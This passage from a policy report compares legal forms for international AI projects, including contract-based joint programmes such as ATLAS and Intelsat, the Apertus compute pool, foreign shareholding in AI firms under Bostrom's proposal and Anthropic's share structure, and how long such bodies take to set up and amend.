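If national institutes will employ the scientists and run the computers anyway, governments may not need a new organisation. They can sign a contract or memorandum that divides the work, and each partner can pay for its own part under its own rules. Supporters argue that such a joint programme can start as soon as a few partners agree, and that governments contribute more willingly when most of the money goes to their own laboratories and suppliers.

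### What goes into the contract

A programme without legal personality cannot hire staff or buy hardware, so one partner, called the lead partner or host, does so in its own name. This exposes the host to some risk. If it orders €50 million of hardware and the other partners fail to pay their shares, the supplier can sue only the host, which must then recover the money from those partners.

The partners set out their duties to one another in a consortium agreement, as partners in EU-funded research projects routinely do. The agreement lists each partner's tasks, creates an assembly to take joint decisions, and caps each partner's liability to the others. It also normally states that the signatories are not forming a legal partnership, because in many countries the members of such a partnership are liable for one another's debts.

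Most contributions are in kind, such as equipment, staff time or computing hours. The partners may also pay cash into a common fund for things that everyone needs but nobody would otherwise supply. In large programmes, a review board made up of the funders checks spending and progress.

Intellectual property needs more care. Suppose one partner brings its own training software, another brings a collection of medical texts, and they train a model together. Under Horizon Europe's default rules, each keeps what it brought but must let the other use it for the project, normally free of charge. If they cannot separate their contributions to the model, they own it jointly, and either may license it to outsiders after giving the other notice and fair compensation. Partners in an AI programme would probably want to require both partners' consent instead, since a single licence could give a competitor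 the model.

A partner that leaves must normally keep licensing whatever the others need to finish the project. The others can expel a partner that persistently fails to do its work, but under the EU's standard grant terms they must then get that work done without extra money.

### ATLAS

The ATLAS collaboration at CERN has lasted for decades under a looser arrangement than this. Its detector, which is 44 metres long and weighs 7,000 tonnes, records particle collisions in the Large Hadron Collider. The collaboration, which built and runs the detector, has more than 3,000 scientists and is not a legal person. The CERN physicist Wells (2022) explains in *Organization and governance of the large LHC experimental collaborations* that CERN, the host, pays for the collider from its member states' contributions, while the participating institutes build most of the detector.

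Every participant must accept CERN's General Conditions, which are legally binding and set out the rules for users and the host's responsibilities. The memoranda that divide the work and the costs are weaker. CERN's *MoU for M&O* (2002), which covers the operation of ATLAS's sister experiment CMS, contains a clause stating that it is "not legally binding" but that success depends on every member adhering to it. The same text is used for all four large experiments at the collider, according to CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding on Maintenance and Operations* (2002). A revision by CERN (2014) kept the clause.

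The funding agencies supervise the work through a resources review board, which meets twice a year. Under CERN's General Conditions, each agency has one representative on the board, alongside managers from CERN and the collaboration. The board agrees the memorandum, monitors the common fund and endorses the operating budget. A committee of outside scientists compares progress with milestones set when CERN approved the experiment and reports any delay to CERN and the agencies, so an institute that falls behind can't easily hide it from its funders.

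Each institute's expected contribution to construction depends on its share in the experiment, for example its share of the authors on ATLAS's papers. The memorandum counts only the parts an institute buys and the outside labour it pays for. It leaves out the institute's own staff, whose salaries vary widely between countries, so the full cost can be considerably higher. The agencies' commitments differ widely. At the end of 2007, Italy's was 45 million Swiss francs and Chile's was 100,000, in 1995 prices (ATLAS 2007). Agencies also contribute to common items in proportion to these commitments, in kind or in cash, with a minimum of 100,000 francs in cash per institute (CERN 2008). ATLAS divides operating costs in proportion to the number of authors with doctorates, which it updates every year.

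The agencies' payment record has been good but not perfect. In 2007, their contributions to ATLAS's operating costs came to 17.09 million francs against spending of 17.18 million, according to a budget report from CERN (2008). The contribution figure is based on invoices, so the near match does not prove that every agency paid on time. The gap was larger for construction that year. Another report from CERN (2008) shows contributions of 5.6 million francs to common projects that cost 11.1 million, with ATLAS carrying the difference in its overall budget. Some of the cash had fallen due years earlier, so this gap does not necessarily mean that any agency defaulted.

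The original commitments also did not cover the whole cost. In October 2002 the review board approved a plan for completing the detector, according to ATLAS's *Recognition and Use of the UK TDAQ Deferral Funding* (2004), and the agencies made further contributions. ATLAS recorded its first collisions in 2009 and helped discover the Higgs boson in 2012.

Wells credits fair sharing, a common goal and "the determination to succeed". The partners also had more practical reasons to deliver. Their scientists wanted data they could not get elsewhere, and a missing component would have spoiled everyone's measurements, including their own. Agencies spent much of their money on their own institutes, so those institutes had reason to defend the project at home. Some agencies also applied pressure. Slovakia, for example, releases each later year's money to its ATLAS scientists based on monitoring by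 the collaboration and the review board.

But ATLAS still relied partly on a treaty, the CERN convention, which secured the collider, the site and a permanent host. American participation also rested on a formal cooperation agreement with CERN, according to U.S. ATLAS. Under that agreement, the United States pledged $531 million in components and services for the collider and its detectors, the American Institute of Physics reports. An AI programme would need a host as dependable as CERN, perhaps a well-funded national laboratory.

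A joint programme could also make only part of its memorandum binding. A CERN memorandum for studying a future muon collider has a handful of binding articles, and participation is otherwise on a "best-efforts" basis. AI partners might similarly make the terms on secrecy and ownership binding but leave the size of each contribution voluntary.

### Intelsat from 1964 to 1973

Intelsat, the first global satellite network, is a better test of whether a joint programme can run something commercially and strategically important. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill tell its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

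In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union had put the first man into space, President Kennedy committed the United States to a global satellite communications system. His administration wanted a quick success that would win over developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network that served only rich countries. In August 1962 Congress passed a law setting up Comsat, a private company that would build the system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half the shares and the public owned the other half. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

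Two linked agreements created Intelsat in August 1964. In the first, the governments of the United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed on a single global satellite system. This agreement was a treaty under international law, but a government could bind itself by signature alone. In the second, each government's chosen telecommunications operator accepted the commercial duties, including a share of the costs. Comsat signed for the United States. Intelsat did not yet have legal personality. The operators owned the satellites jointly, and Comsat managed the system for them under a committee on which they voted.

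Each operator's quota determined how much it paid and how many votes it had. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic and of domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Counting these domestic calls raised the American share because it included calls to places such as Hawaii. New members could together take up to 17% of the total, and every founder's quota would shrink in proportion.

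| Operators from | Quota in 1964 | Quota if new members took all 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 50.6% |
| Western Europe | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| New members | 0% | 17% |

Hadshar and MacAskill give the first American quota as 60.1%, but the 1964 agreement set it at 61%. Only 61% fits the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that they also report, since the same reduction would have taken a 60.1% quota down to 49.9%.

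The United States could therefore block any decision. But to pass fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European operator had to agree. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days on certain matters, including the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5%, and the votes of those three allies were enough. In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously.

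Comsat contracted the technical work out to competing companies. Members received free access to inventions and technical data. Their companies could expect contracts in proportion to each member's investment, but only if their bids were competitive on price and quality. The first satellite went up in April 1965, only eight months after the agreements, because Comsat had already ordered it. By 1969 the network covered the world, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

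The European governments had accepted these terms because they could not yet build a rival system, and because the United States promised to renegotiate. The talks began in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect four years later. They turned Intelsat into an international organisation with legal personality and an assembly in which each country had one vote. A board supervised daily business, and seats on it depended on members' shares. The United States could no longer hold more than 40% of the board's votes, however much it used the system, and Comsat had to hand over management by 1979. Members could also set up separate regional networks, which the 1964 arrangements had ruled out, if they followed an agreed procedure.

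Intelsat's first phase is therefore good evidence that a programme run by contract can build something quickly while governments negotiate a permanent organisation. It is weaker evidence that such a programme can last, because the junior partners demanded a treaty organisation that would give them more power at the first opportunity. Intelsat also began with an agreement between governments.

### Intelsat as a model for AI

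Hadshar and MacAskill think Intelsat would be a useful model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Like satellites, AGI would have mainly commercial uses, so Intelsat may be a closer precedent than CERN or the Manhattan Project. They leave open whether an international project is desirable.

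The case begins with the reasons the United States shared satellite communications technology that it could have developed alone. Comsat had money and a large technical lead, and no foreign government was pressing Washington for a partnership. But other countries had to allow ground stations on their territory, and imposing a system on them would have won the United States fewer friends. The allies gained access to the technology and some influence over its use. A similar bargain over AGI could give the United States access to allied researchers and money, and give its allies a say in a technology they might otherwise have to buy on American terms.

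How the parties negotiated also matters. The United States negotiated with a few allies instead of through the United Nations, the Europeans bargained as a group, and everyone could leave their hardest disagreements for the later agreements. The Americans accepted less influence later in return for control over early decisions, such as which type of satellite to build.

Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge several differences between satellites and AGI, some of which could help. The United States depends on allies for AI chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML, so those allies could negotiate better terms than Europe got in 1964. But a deal would also be harder because AGI would have greater military importance and the United States might refuse to share it. Hadshar and MacAskill think a small group of close allies could still agree.

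The most awkward difference is who controls the technology. The US government had developed much of the early satellite technology and was the only Western supplier of rockets, so it could keep AT&T from taking over the market. Private companies now own almost all the AI chips and already sell their models around the world. An American president who wanted an Intelsat for AI would first have to win over those companies or restrain them by law.

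MacAskill goes further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed not to train frontier models. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no vote.

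With 52%, the United States could take most decisions alone. Major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Without the second condition, the United States could also take major decisions alone if companies bought all the equity on sale, because it would then hold 52 of the 77 percentage points that carried votes, or 67.5%. MacAskill's draft of the founding agreement leaves out the second condition.

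The founders would also have technical safeguards. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down with kill switches. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so nobody could use them unless two thirds agreed. These measures could stop a partner from misusing the model, but they could not force a partner to supply chips or money.

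MacAskill drafts a treaty because his plan includes two rules that a contract between laboratories cannot impose on other companies or countries. Members would have to get the project's approval before anyone trained a model with more than 10²⁷ operations (individual computer calculations), and they would exclude uncooperative countries from AI-related trade. Although his proposal borrows Intelsat's weighted votes and temporary first phase, it therefore supports a treaty organisation more than a joint programme.

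### The computing pool for Apertus

Public institutions and companies in several countries already share computers for AI without an agreement between governments. The computers handle inference for Apertus, which means they run the trained model to answer users' questions. Apertus is an open language model that the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released in September 2025.

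A nonprofit service called the Public AI Inference Utility coordinates the pool. According to Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025), partners donate time on their own computers, and software sends each question to a machine with spare capacity, whichever country it is in. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Austria's Exoscale, AI Singapore and Australia's National Computational Infrastructure. For the first month, they provided more than 115,000 hours on graphics processors in 20 clusters (Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025)). That equals about 160 chips running continuously. The time reported for EFAI is about 70 times greater.

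The legal arrangements are simple. Organisations that want to contribute tell the service what computers they can offer, then receive a technical guide and a partnership agreement, as Public AI's *Become an Inference Partner* explains. Users contract with Metagov, an existing American nonprofit, according to Public AI's *Terms and Privacy* (2025). The founders therefore did not have to register a new company before launching the service.

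Funding is less secure. Amazon contributed about $124,000 in computing credits for three months. The credits lasted longer than expected, and at the end of November 2025 the pool began adding Intel-supported servers, which run smaller models, including the smaller version of Apertus (Public AI's *Behind the scenes* (2026)). Free access still depends on donated computing time and advertising, although the organisers hope governments and public institutions will provide long-term support.

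The pool has lasted long enough to serve a new version, Apertus 1.5, which appeared in July 2026 (Public AI, *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that people had downloaded Apertus four million times by its first anniversary, though it remained weak on key tasks. Its technical lead, Imanol Schlag, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the aim is trustworthy and transparent AI, not competition with private frontier models.

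In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Jacob Taylor and Joshua Tan present the pool as the start of a new kind of international cooperation, based on shared infrastructure instead of treaties. They argue that great-power rivalry has paralysed the treaty-based institutions, and that mid-sized countries can gain more by building things together. Taylor is a fellow at the Brookings Institution. Tan co-founded Metagov and led the "Airbus for AI" brief, so he is partly judging his own project.

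They would first expand the pool and then create an international laboratory to train basic models that anyone could use free of charge. National laboratories and companies such as Mistral could then shift up to 70% of their spending on initial training to adapting and distributing models. The abstract of a related paper, Taylor and Tan's *AI Multilateralism*, proposes that a small coalition of mid-sized countries and public-interest partners co-own computers, data, models and evaluation tools. Its 36-month plan would start with pilot projects in green energy trade, valuing nature and monitoring biological threats.

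The pool supports the first step of this plan better than the second. Its partners don't co-own anything, because each keeps its own machines. Questions to a chatbot are easy to spread across countries, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes the pool as a way to keep open models available, but also points out that resources are split among so many separate public projects that none has had enough computing power to train a frontier model. To train one, governments would have to commit far more computing time to a single project than Apertus's donors have given.

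### If a partner fails to deliver

The main objection to a joint programme is that nobody can compel a partner to deliver what it promised. A partner can ignore a non-binding memorandum without legal consequences. A binding contract is better, but if a partner fails to supply chips, a court will usually award money rather than order it to supply them, and by then the programme's model may be out of date.

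Supporters can reply that partners deliver when they would lose more by stopping than by continuing, and the three cases support this in different ways. An institute that abandoned its part of ATLAS would have damaged an experiment its own scientists needed. An operator that left Intelsat would have lost its share of the only global network. Amazon would have lost little by leaving the Apertus pool, but the other partners could have answered most of the questions without it.

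This reply is weaker for a joint frontier model. ATLAS's partners had to keep cooperating to receive new data, but a partner in an AI programme could copy the finished model and then stop paying. The others could reduce that risk by keeping the weights with the host and giving partners access over the internet, or by handing over the weights only after everyone had paid. A partner that left with a copy would also soon want the programme's newer models, but only if they were still competitive.

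The partners' size also matters. Comsat could probably have carried on if a small operator had stopped paying, because the United States had the money and technology to build the system alone. A group of mid-sized countries would have no such partner. If one of five countries provided the only large data centre and withdrew it halfway through a training run, the other four could claim damages but would have nowhere to finish the work.

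A contract is enough for work that partners can divide or replace, such as preparing data, serving models and joint testing, which the network of national AI safety institutes already does voluntarily. For a large training run, the partners would be wise to pay in advance and reserve computers at a second site before they start.

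## The case for buying shares in existing AI companies

Countries that lack the computers for a large training run could buy part of a company that has them. Unlike the founders of a joint company, they would not have to negotiate articles of association. If the company is publicly traded, a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) can usually buy a small stake within days, without asking any other government.

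The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that ordinary companies develop AGI, that people and governments worldwide own shares in them, and that the home government regulates them. He calls this "basically the status quo", because investors anywhere could already buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and the main chip makers. He isn't strongly committed to the plan and offers it mainly for comparison with more radical ones.

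### How Open Global Investment would work

Bostrom's example is an imaginary American company, AGI Corp. Anyone could buy its shares, including rivals of the United States, perhaps up to a limit of 20% for any one country. Voting power need not be proportional to investment. A class A share might carry one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share 1,000, and only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could buy class B or C shares. Ideally, charities with a mission to benefit all of humanity would also own a significant part of the company.

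AGI Corp would have stronger governance than most large firms, with a board that meets more often and has its own resources for overseeing management. It could also be a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose.

Shares would be worth little to foreigners if the United States could seize the company once it succeeded, so many of the plan's provisions are meant to deter seizure. AGI Corp could keep data centres and model weights abroad, or hold intellectual property through foreign companies, much as oil firms protect themselves in unstable countries. American leaders would promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom also counts on self-interest, since politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would lose money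 if a government took the company over.

Foreign states could hold cryptographic keys to the American data centres, which would run only while enough of those states kept sending a signal. If nine states held keys and the data centres needed four signals to run, they would halt once any six states stopped sending theirs.

The US government would set safety standards and could block a product or stop development until the company met them. Bostrom thinks AI may advance too fast for written rules. In that case, officials might have to work inside the company, or the government and the company might form a public-private partnership. Other governments would regulate how people used the products in their own countries.

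He leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. A single company with a large lead could pause to test its safeguards without being overtaken, and governments could help it by restricting its rivals' access to chips. Several companies would compete on price and leave more of the benefit to customers.

### Why Bostrom prefers shares to a joint project

Some Americans want a national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Bostrom objects that a nationalised project would need enormous public funding and would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He adds that the government alone could approve the release of a dangerous system. With AGI Corp, either the company or the government could block the release, which he calls a "dual veto".

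A CERN for AGI would also need public money, and Bostrom doubts it could work as fast as a company. He thinks it would struggle to keep secrets, because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. He grants that it could be fairer between countries and more acceptable to the great powers.

Intelsat is closer to Bostrom's model, because its members earned a return on their investment. But AGI Corp would also admit private investors, which would reduce the burden on governments and give influential people a reason to oppose seizure of the company. Bostrom concedes that an Intelsat for AGI might look more legitimate than a foreign company, and that its non-American members might avoid American tax on their share of the profits. None of these models would by itself stop rivals from running their own projects.

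Bostrom argues that American property rights may be more reliable than American promises to other governments. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed agreements on atomic research, including a commitment to continue full cooperation after the war, but Congress ended that cooperation in 1946. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides even a treaty that the Senate has approved. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment requires the US government to compensate owners when it takes their property, and foreign shareholders can sue for that compensation. Bostrom acknowledges exceptions, such as asset freezes during national security crises.

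Compensation for a takeover protects an investor better than it protects a government that needs the technology. If the United States took over AGI Corp and paid the full market price, Singapore would get its money back but might have no access to the models.

### What a share gives a state

A shareholder benefits if the share price rises, receives dividends if the board pays them, may have a vote, and can read what the company publishes. Shares don't entitle their owner to the company's products, so a fund that owns shares in a carmaker still has to buy any cars it wants.

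| What a state may want | What a share provides | What else the state would need |
|---|---|---|
| A financial return | Any rise in the share price, and dividends if the board pays them | Nothing |
| Guaranteed access to models | Nothing | A supply contract, and the home government's permission to export |
| A say over safety | A vote, if that class of share has one | A board seat, a veto or the power to regulate |
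| Information about dangerous abilities | Accounts and general warnings to investors | An agreement to test the models |
| Control of the weights | Nothing | A licence and a copy on its own territory |

Bostrom lists six ways in which a foreign government could influence AGI Corp. It could vote its shares, sue if the company was a public benefit corporation and neglected its purpose, regulate the company's products at home, put diplomatic pressure on the US government, invoke international agreements or, as a last resort, seize data centres on its own territory. Only the vote and the lawsuit depend on owning shares. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, a shareholder with $2 million of stock in a large listed company can bring such a suit, but the court would consider only whether the directors had balanced the competing interests properly.

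A government could ask for a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions. Bostrom considers a government-held golden share a mild form of nationalisation. An AI company would have little reason to give one to a foreign state, and the US government can block foreign investments or limit the investors' votes.

### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public in November 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the base offering raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, making it the biggest stock market debut on record. Anthropic (2026) announced that the total came to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, after the banks used their option to buy more shares. The company was worth just under $1.8 trillion at the end of the first day of trading.

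The flotation made it far easier for foreign states to own part of a frontier AI developer, as Bostrom's plan requires. It gave them almost no power over the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus from October, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors, including the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
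| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their task is to help the company balance profit with its public purpose. The trust elects most of the directors, and the founders can outvote everyone else on the rest, so a fund that bought every class A share on the market could not choose a single director against their wishes. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the prospectus warns class A shareholders that they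 "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes.

There are two exceptions. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use their special share, its votes split in the same proportions as the class A votes. The share also disappears if their joint company has fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The trust would still choose most of the board after that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust until enough founders have left, and that the trust will run Anthropic once they have.

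Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic over three rounds before the flotation and now owns about 1% of the company, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report. At the offering valuation, that stake was worth about $15 billion, roughly three times what GIC paid. If GIC holds class A shares, it has about half a percent of the votes, or slightly more because class N shares don't vote. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to pay no dividends, so GIC would have to sell shares to collect its gains. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reports that GIC intends to stay invested.

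A larger stake would not change much. Bostrom suggests a limit of 20% for one country. Buying that much of Anthropic would have cost about $300 billion at the offering valuation, and the founders could still outvote the buyer. The €10 billion that five states pooled in the earlier example of a joint company would have bought less than 1%.

Anthropic's suppliers have a better way to gain influence than owning shares. Seven companies, including Nvidia, Google and TSMC, bought $26 billion of non-voting class N shares alongside the flotation, but Anthropic also depends on several of them for chips, computing power or finance. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers loans to help pay for it. A country with spare electricity or sites for data centres could bargain in the same way and ask for guaranteed access to models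 in return. It would have the most leverage when the company needed something from it. A fund that buys shares on the stock exchange has no such leverage, because its money goes to the previous owner, not the company.

### Objections and replies

Bostrom's plan leaves the home country with most of the power over the company. He accepts that the US government might restrict exports of the strongest systems on military grounds, and that China might continue its own projects even if it owned many shares in AGI Corp. He replies that China would have more reason to compete with a nationalised American project, which would give it no profits or votes. This answers supporters of a Manhattan Project well, but it does not help a mid-sized country choose between buying shares and joining a laboratory that would give it a copy of the weights. Foreign states also hold neither half of the dual veto. Foreign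 shareholders had no say when the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026.

In the online discussion under the paper, a reader asked whether the plan could work in China, where property rights are weaker and the state interferes more in companies. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version less likely, but not less desirable if investors' rights there were reasonably secure.

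Critics also object that wealth would decide who has influence. Bostrom agrees that people in poor countries would have very little, but asks what the realistic alternative is. Governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf, and taxes on the profits would pay for public services. He thinks a project under the United Nations would be more inclusive but unlikely to get support or funding from the powerful.

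He supports this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90–0.92 for share ownership worldwide. It would be 0.96 for a nationalised American project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, so shares are slightly fairer by this measure.

The comparison works for money but not for votes at a company like Anthropic. If investors own class A shares as unequally as they own shares in general, the founders' 50.1% of votes raises the coefficient for votes to between 0.95 (1 − 0.499 × 0.10) and 0.96 (1 − 0.499 × 0.08). That is about as unequal as the nationalised project, even before counting the trust's power over the board. Bostrom's example allows special shares for founders, though he would ideally spread both profits and votes widely.

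One reader, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, objected that the plan would legitimise a huge windfall for founders and early investors who the reader thought had made the world less safe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating money that people had invested under existing rules. He said governments could still tax enormous gains more heavily, but rates close to 100% would amount to confiscation and not fit his model.

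Another reader worried that profit-seeking would corrupt AI companies, as it had the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The reader wanted governments to restrict harmful business and pay for socially useful AI. Bostrom answered that officials and heads of charities misuse their positions too, and that his plan allows both restrictions and public prizes. The reader pointed out that if the plan included heavy public spending and rules the companies disliked, it would lose two of the advantages he claims for it over a CERN or a Manhattan Project for AI. Bostrom replied that companies would still prefer government investors to nationalisation. That may be true, but the reader has a point, because each added safeguard makes the plan more expensive or harder for the companies to accept.

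Anthropic's trust is meant to protect the company's public purpose from shareholder pressure. It can do so because ordinary shareholders cannot remove the directors it chooses. A foreign government that bought shares hoping to make the company more careful could not remove them either.

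## How long each form takes to set up, and whether it can be changed later

A fund can buy shares within days, but governments need much longer to found a joint body. The founding dates of seven such bodies only partly support the most common argument for avoiding a treaty, which is that it saves time. The two quickest were founded without a treaty in nine months each, but European XFEL, a company, took longer to found than CERN, which was founded by treaty.

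### Founding times

In this table, a treaty organisation's legal founding date is the date its treaty entered into force. ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners, including the EU, the United States, Russia and China, are building in southern France.

| Body | Form | First formal proposal | Legal founding | Start of work | Proposal to founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Treaty organisation | December 1949 | September 1954 | May 1954 (construction) | 4 years 9 months |
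| ITER | Treaty organisation | November 1985 | October 2007 | 2010 (construction of buildings) | 21 years 11 months |
| European XFEL | Company, with a convention | October 2002 | September 2009 | January 2009 (construction) | 6 years 11 months |
| Global Fund | Foundation | April 2001 | January 2002 | April 2002 (first grants) | 9 months |
| EuroHPC | Joint undertaking | January 2018 | October 2018 | November 2018 | 9 months |
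| WAICO | Treaty organisation | July 2025 | Signed July 2026, apparently not in force | Not yet | Over 16 months so far |
| EFAI | Nonprofit | October 2025 | Launched December 2026, apparently not yet founded | Planned for spring 2027 | Almost 14 months so far |

The dates for EFAI are the least certain. The first date is based on the assumption that EFAI grew out of the Frontier AI Initiative, which the Commission announced in an October 2025 strategy. A Franco-German summit in Berlin that November also promoted European work on frontier AI, according to the Council of the European Union's *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (2025). The Commission promised at EFAI's launch to fast-track approvals for "the establishment of the EDIC", according to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). An EDIC is one of the ready-made forms in EU law, and it could be the laboratory itself or only the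 body through which governments contribute. Either way, the governments launched the project before they had finished creating its legal structure.

The table cannot show how much of each delay was due to the legal form. ITER's partners spent years on the design, and the United States left in 1999 and returned in 2003. The partners then argued for a year and a half over whether to build in France or Japan before choosing France in June 2005. The treaty entered into force 28 months later. Even if the treaty caused all 28 months of delay, that is only about a tenth of the total. A company would have faced the same disputes over site and cost. European XFEL is a company, and its owners also argued over money.

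The quick cases were also easier. The Global Fund gives grants, so its founders did not have to agree on where to build anything. Governments that already agree may be more willing to use a simple legal form, in which case their agreement explains the speed better than the form does. The table also leaves out projects that never produced a founding document.

The time between signing a treaty and its entry into force is a better guide to how much time a treaty adds. It was 15 months for CERN, 11 for ITER and 22 for the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope project. These figures probably underestimate the delay, because negotiators also need time to draft a text that parliaments will accept. For AI, a delay of one or two years is expensive. If the cost of a leading training run grows 2.4-fold a year, a budget that covers one run at signature will cover less than half of one after 11 months,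 and about a fifth after 22.

Governments can start some of the work before a treaty takes effect. Eleven countries set up a provisional council for CERN in 1952, which hired staff and chose Geneva as the site. Construction began there four months before the full convention took effect. ITER's partners agreed to apply their treaty provisionally from the day they signed it.

The two quickest bodies relied on existing organisations. The World Health Organization employed the Global Fund's staff until the end of 2008, and the Commission ran EuroHPC for almost two years. A new AI body that had to recruit its own administrators from the start would probably take longer to set up, even without a treaty.

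### The Square Kilometre Array

The partners in the Square Kilometre Array (SKA) used both a company and a treaty organisation. The project is building two giant radio telescopes, one in Australia and one in South Africa, and has its headquarters near Manchester in Britain. From 2005 a small office coordinated the work, but it had no legal personality, so the University of Manchester acted for it.

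In April 2011 the partners signed a letter of intent to found a company. The SKA Organisation, a British company limited by guarantee, began that November with a staff of 11, according to *History of the SKA project*, an account by SKAO, the treaty organisation that later replaced the company. The company had to finish choosing the sites, deliver the telescopes' design and establish a permanent form of governance. Its members were funding bodies and government departments, according to ESCAPE, a European research project in astronomy and particle physics.

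The company made quick progress. The partners chose the two sites in 2012, and international consortia began the detailed design in 2013. The first proposal to replace the company with a treaty organisation came that October, less than two years after the company was founded.

SKAO attributes its change from a British company to a treaty organisation mainly to the need to move equipment, money and people easily across borders. The project had three host countries and more than a dozen participating nations. A British company has no general right to import antennas into South Africa duty-free or bring in engineers without the usual permits, though a host government can grant exceptions. A treaty can secure these privileges in every member country and bind governments to pay for construction. European XFEL is a company that built a large facility, but it has one main host country and its own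 convention.

The change of form took more than five years. Formal negotiations, led by Italy, began in 2015 and produced an agreed text in May 2018, which seven countries signed in March 2019. It could enter into force only after five of them had ratified it, including the three host countries, Australia, South Africa and Britain, so any host could have blocked the new organisation. The signatories met this condition in December 2020, and the SKA Observatory came into being on 15 January 2021. Its first Council meeting, which the founders had hoped to hold in June 2020, took place in February 2021. Because the Observatory was a new legal person, it also had to take over the company's work.

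| Stage | What it could do | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| University office, 2005–2011 | Coordinate the research of separate institutes | Legal personality |
| British company, 2011–2021 | Employ staff, complete the site selection, direct the design | Treaty commitments from governments, and privileges in all the host countries |
| Treaty organisation, since 2021 | Award construction contracts, build and run the telescopes | Full participation by countries that had not completed their national procedures |

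The company was set up about eight months after the letter of intent, and the Observatory more than seven years after a treaty organisation was first proposed. This difference is a weaker argument against treaties than it seems, because engineers were designing the telescopes for most of those seven years. The telescopes passed their final overall design review in December 2019, and the Council approved construction in June 2021. The treaty therefore delayed construction by at most 18 months, and probably less, because the company was still reviewing its plans for building and running the telescopes during part of that time.

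The conversion also left some partners outside the new organisation at first. *The launch of the SKA Observatory* (2021), an article from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lists only six member states at the launch. Canada, France, Germany, India and several others had taken part in the design but were observers, waiting to complete their national processes. China was also an observer, although it had signed the convention. Canada, France, Germany and India had still not joined in April 2022.

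This did not stop construction. In the nine months after the Council's approval, the Observatory awarded 35 major contracts, mainly for software, worth almost €134 million. An AI laboratory would have more trouble if one of its largest funders spent two years as an observer, because the laboratory would have to buy its chips without that country's money.

### Changing the rules

An AI body will probably have to change its rules more often than a telescope project. Its founders may want to add a new task, admit a country with spare electricity or restrict access to a dangerous model. The legal form partly determines how quickly they can do so.

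| Form | Who must normally agree | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Owners with about three quarters of the votes, or more if the articles require it | Days or weeks once the owners agree |
| Foundation | The board for internal rules; often a public authority for the purpose | One board meeting for internal rules, much longer for the purpose |
| Joint undertaking | The Commission, which must propose the change, and a qualified majority of the Council | Five to ten months for EuroHPC's three revisions |
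| Treaty organisation | All members or a large majority, each using its own national procedure | Often years |

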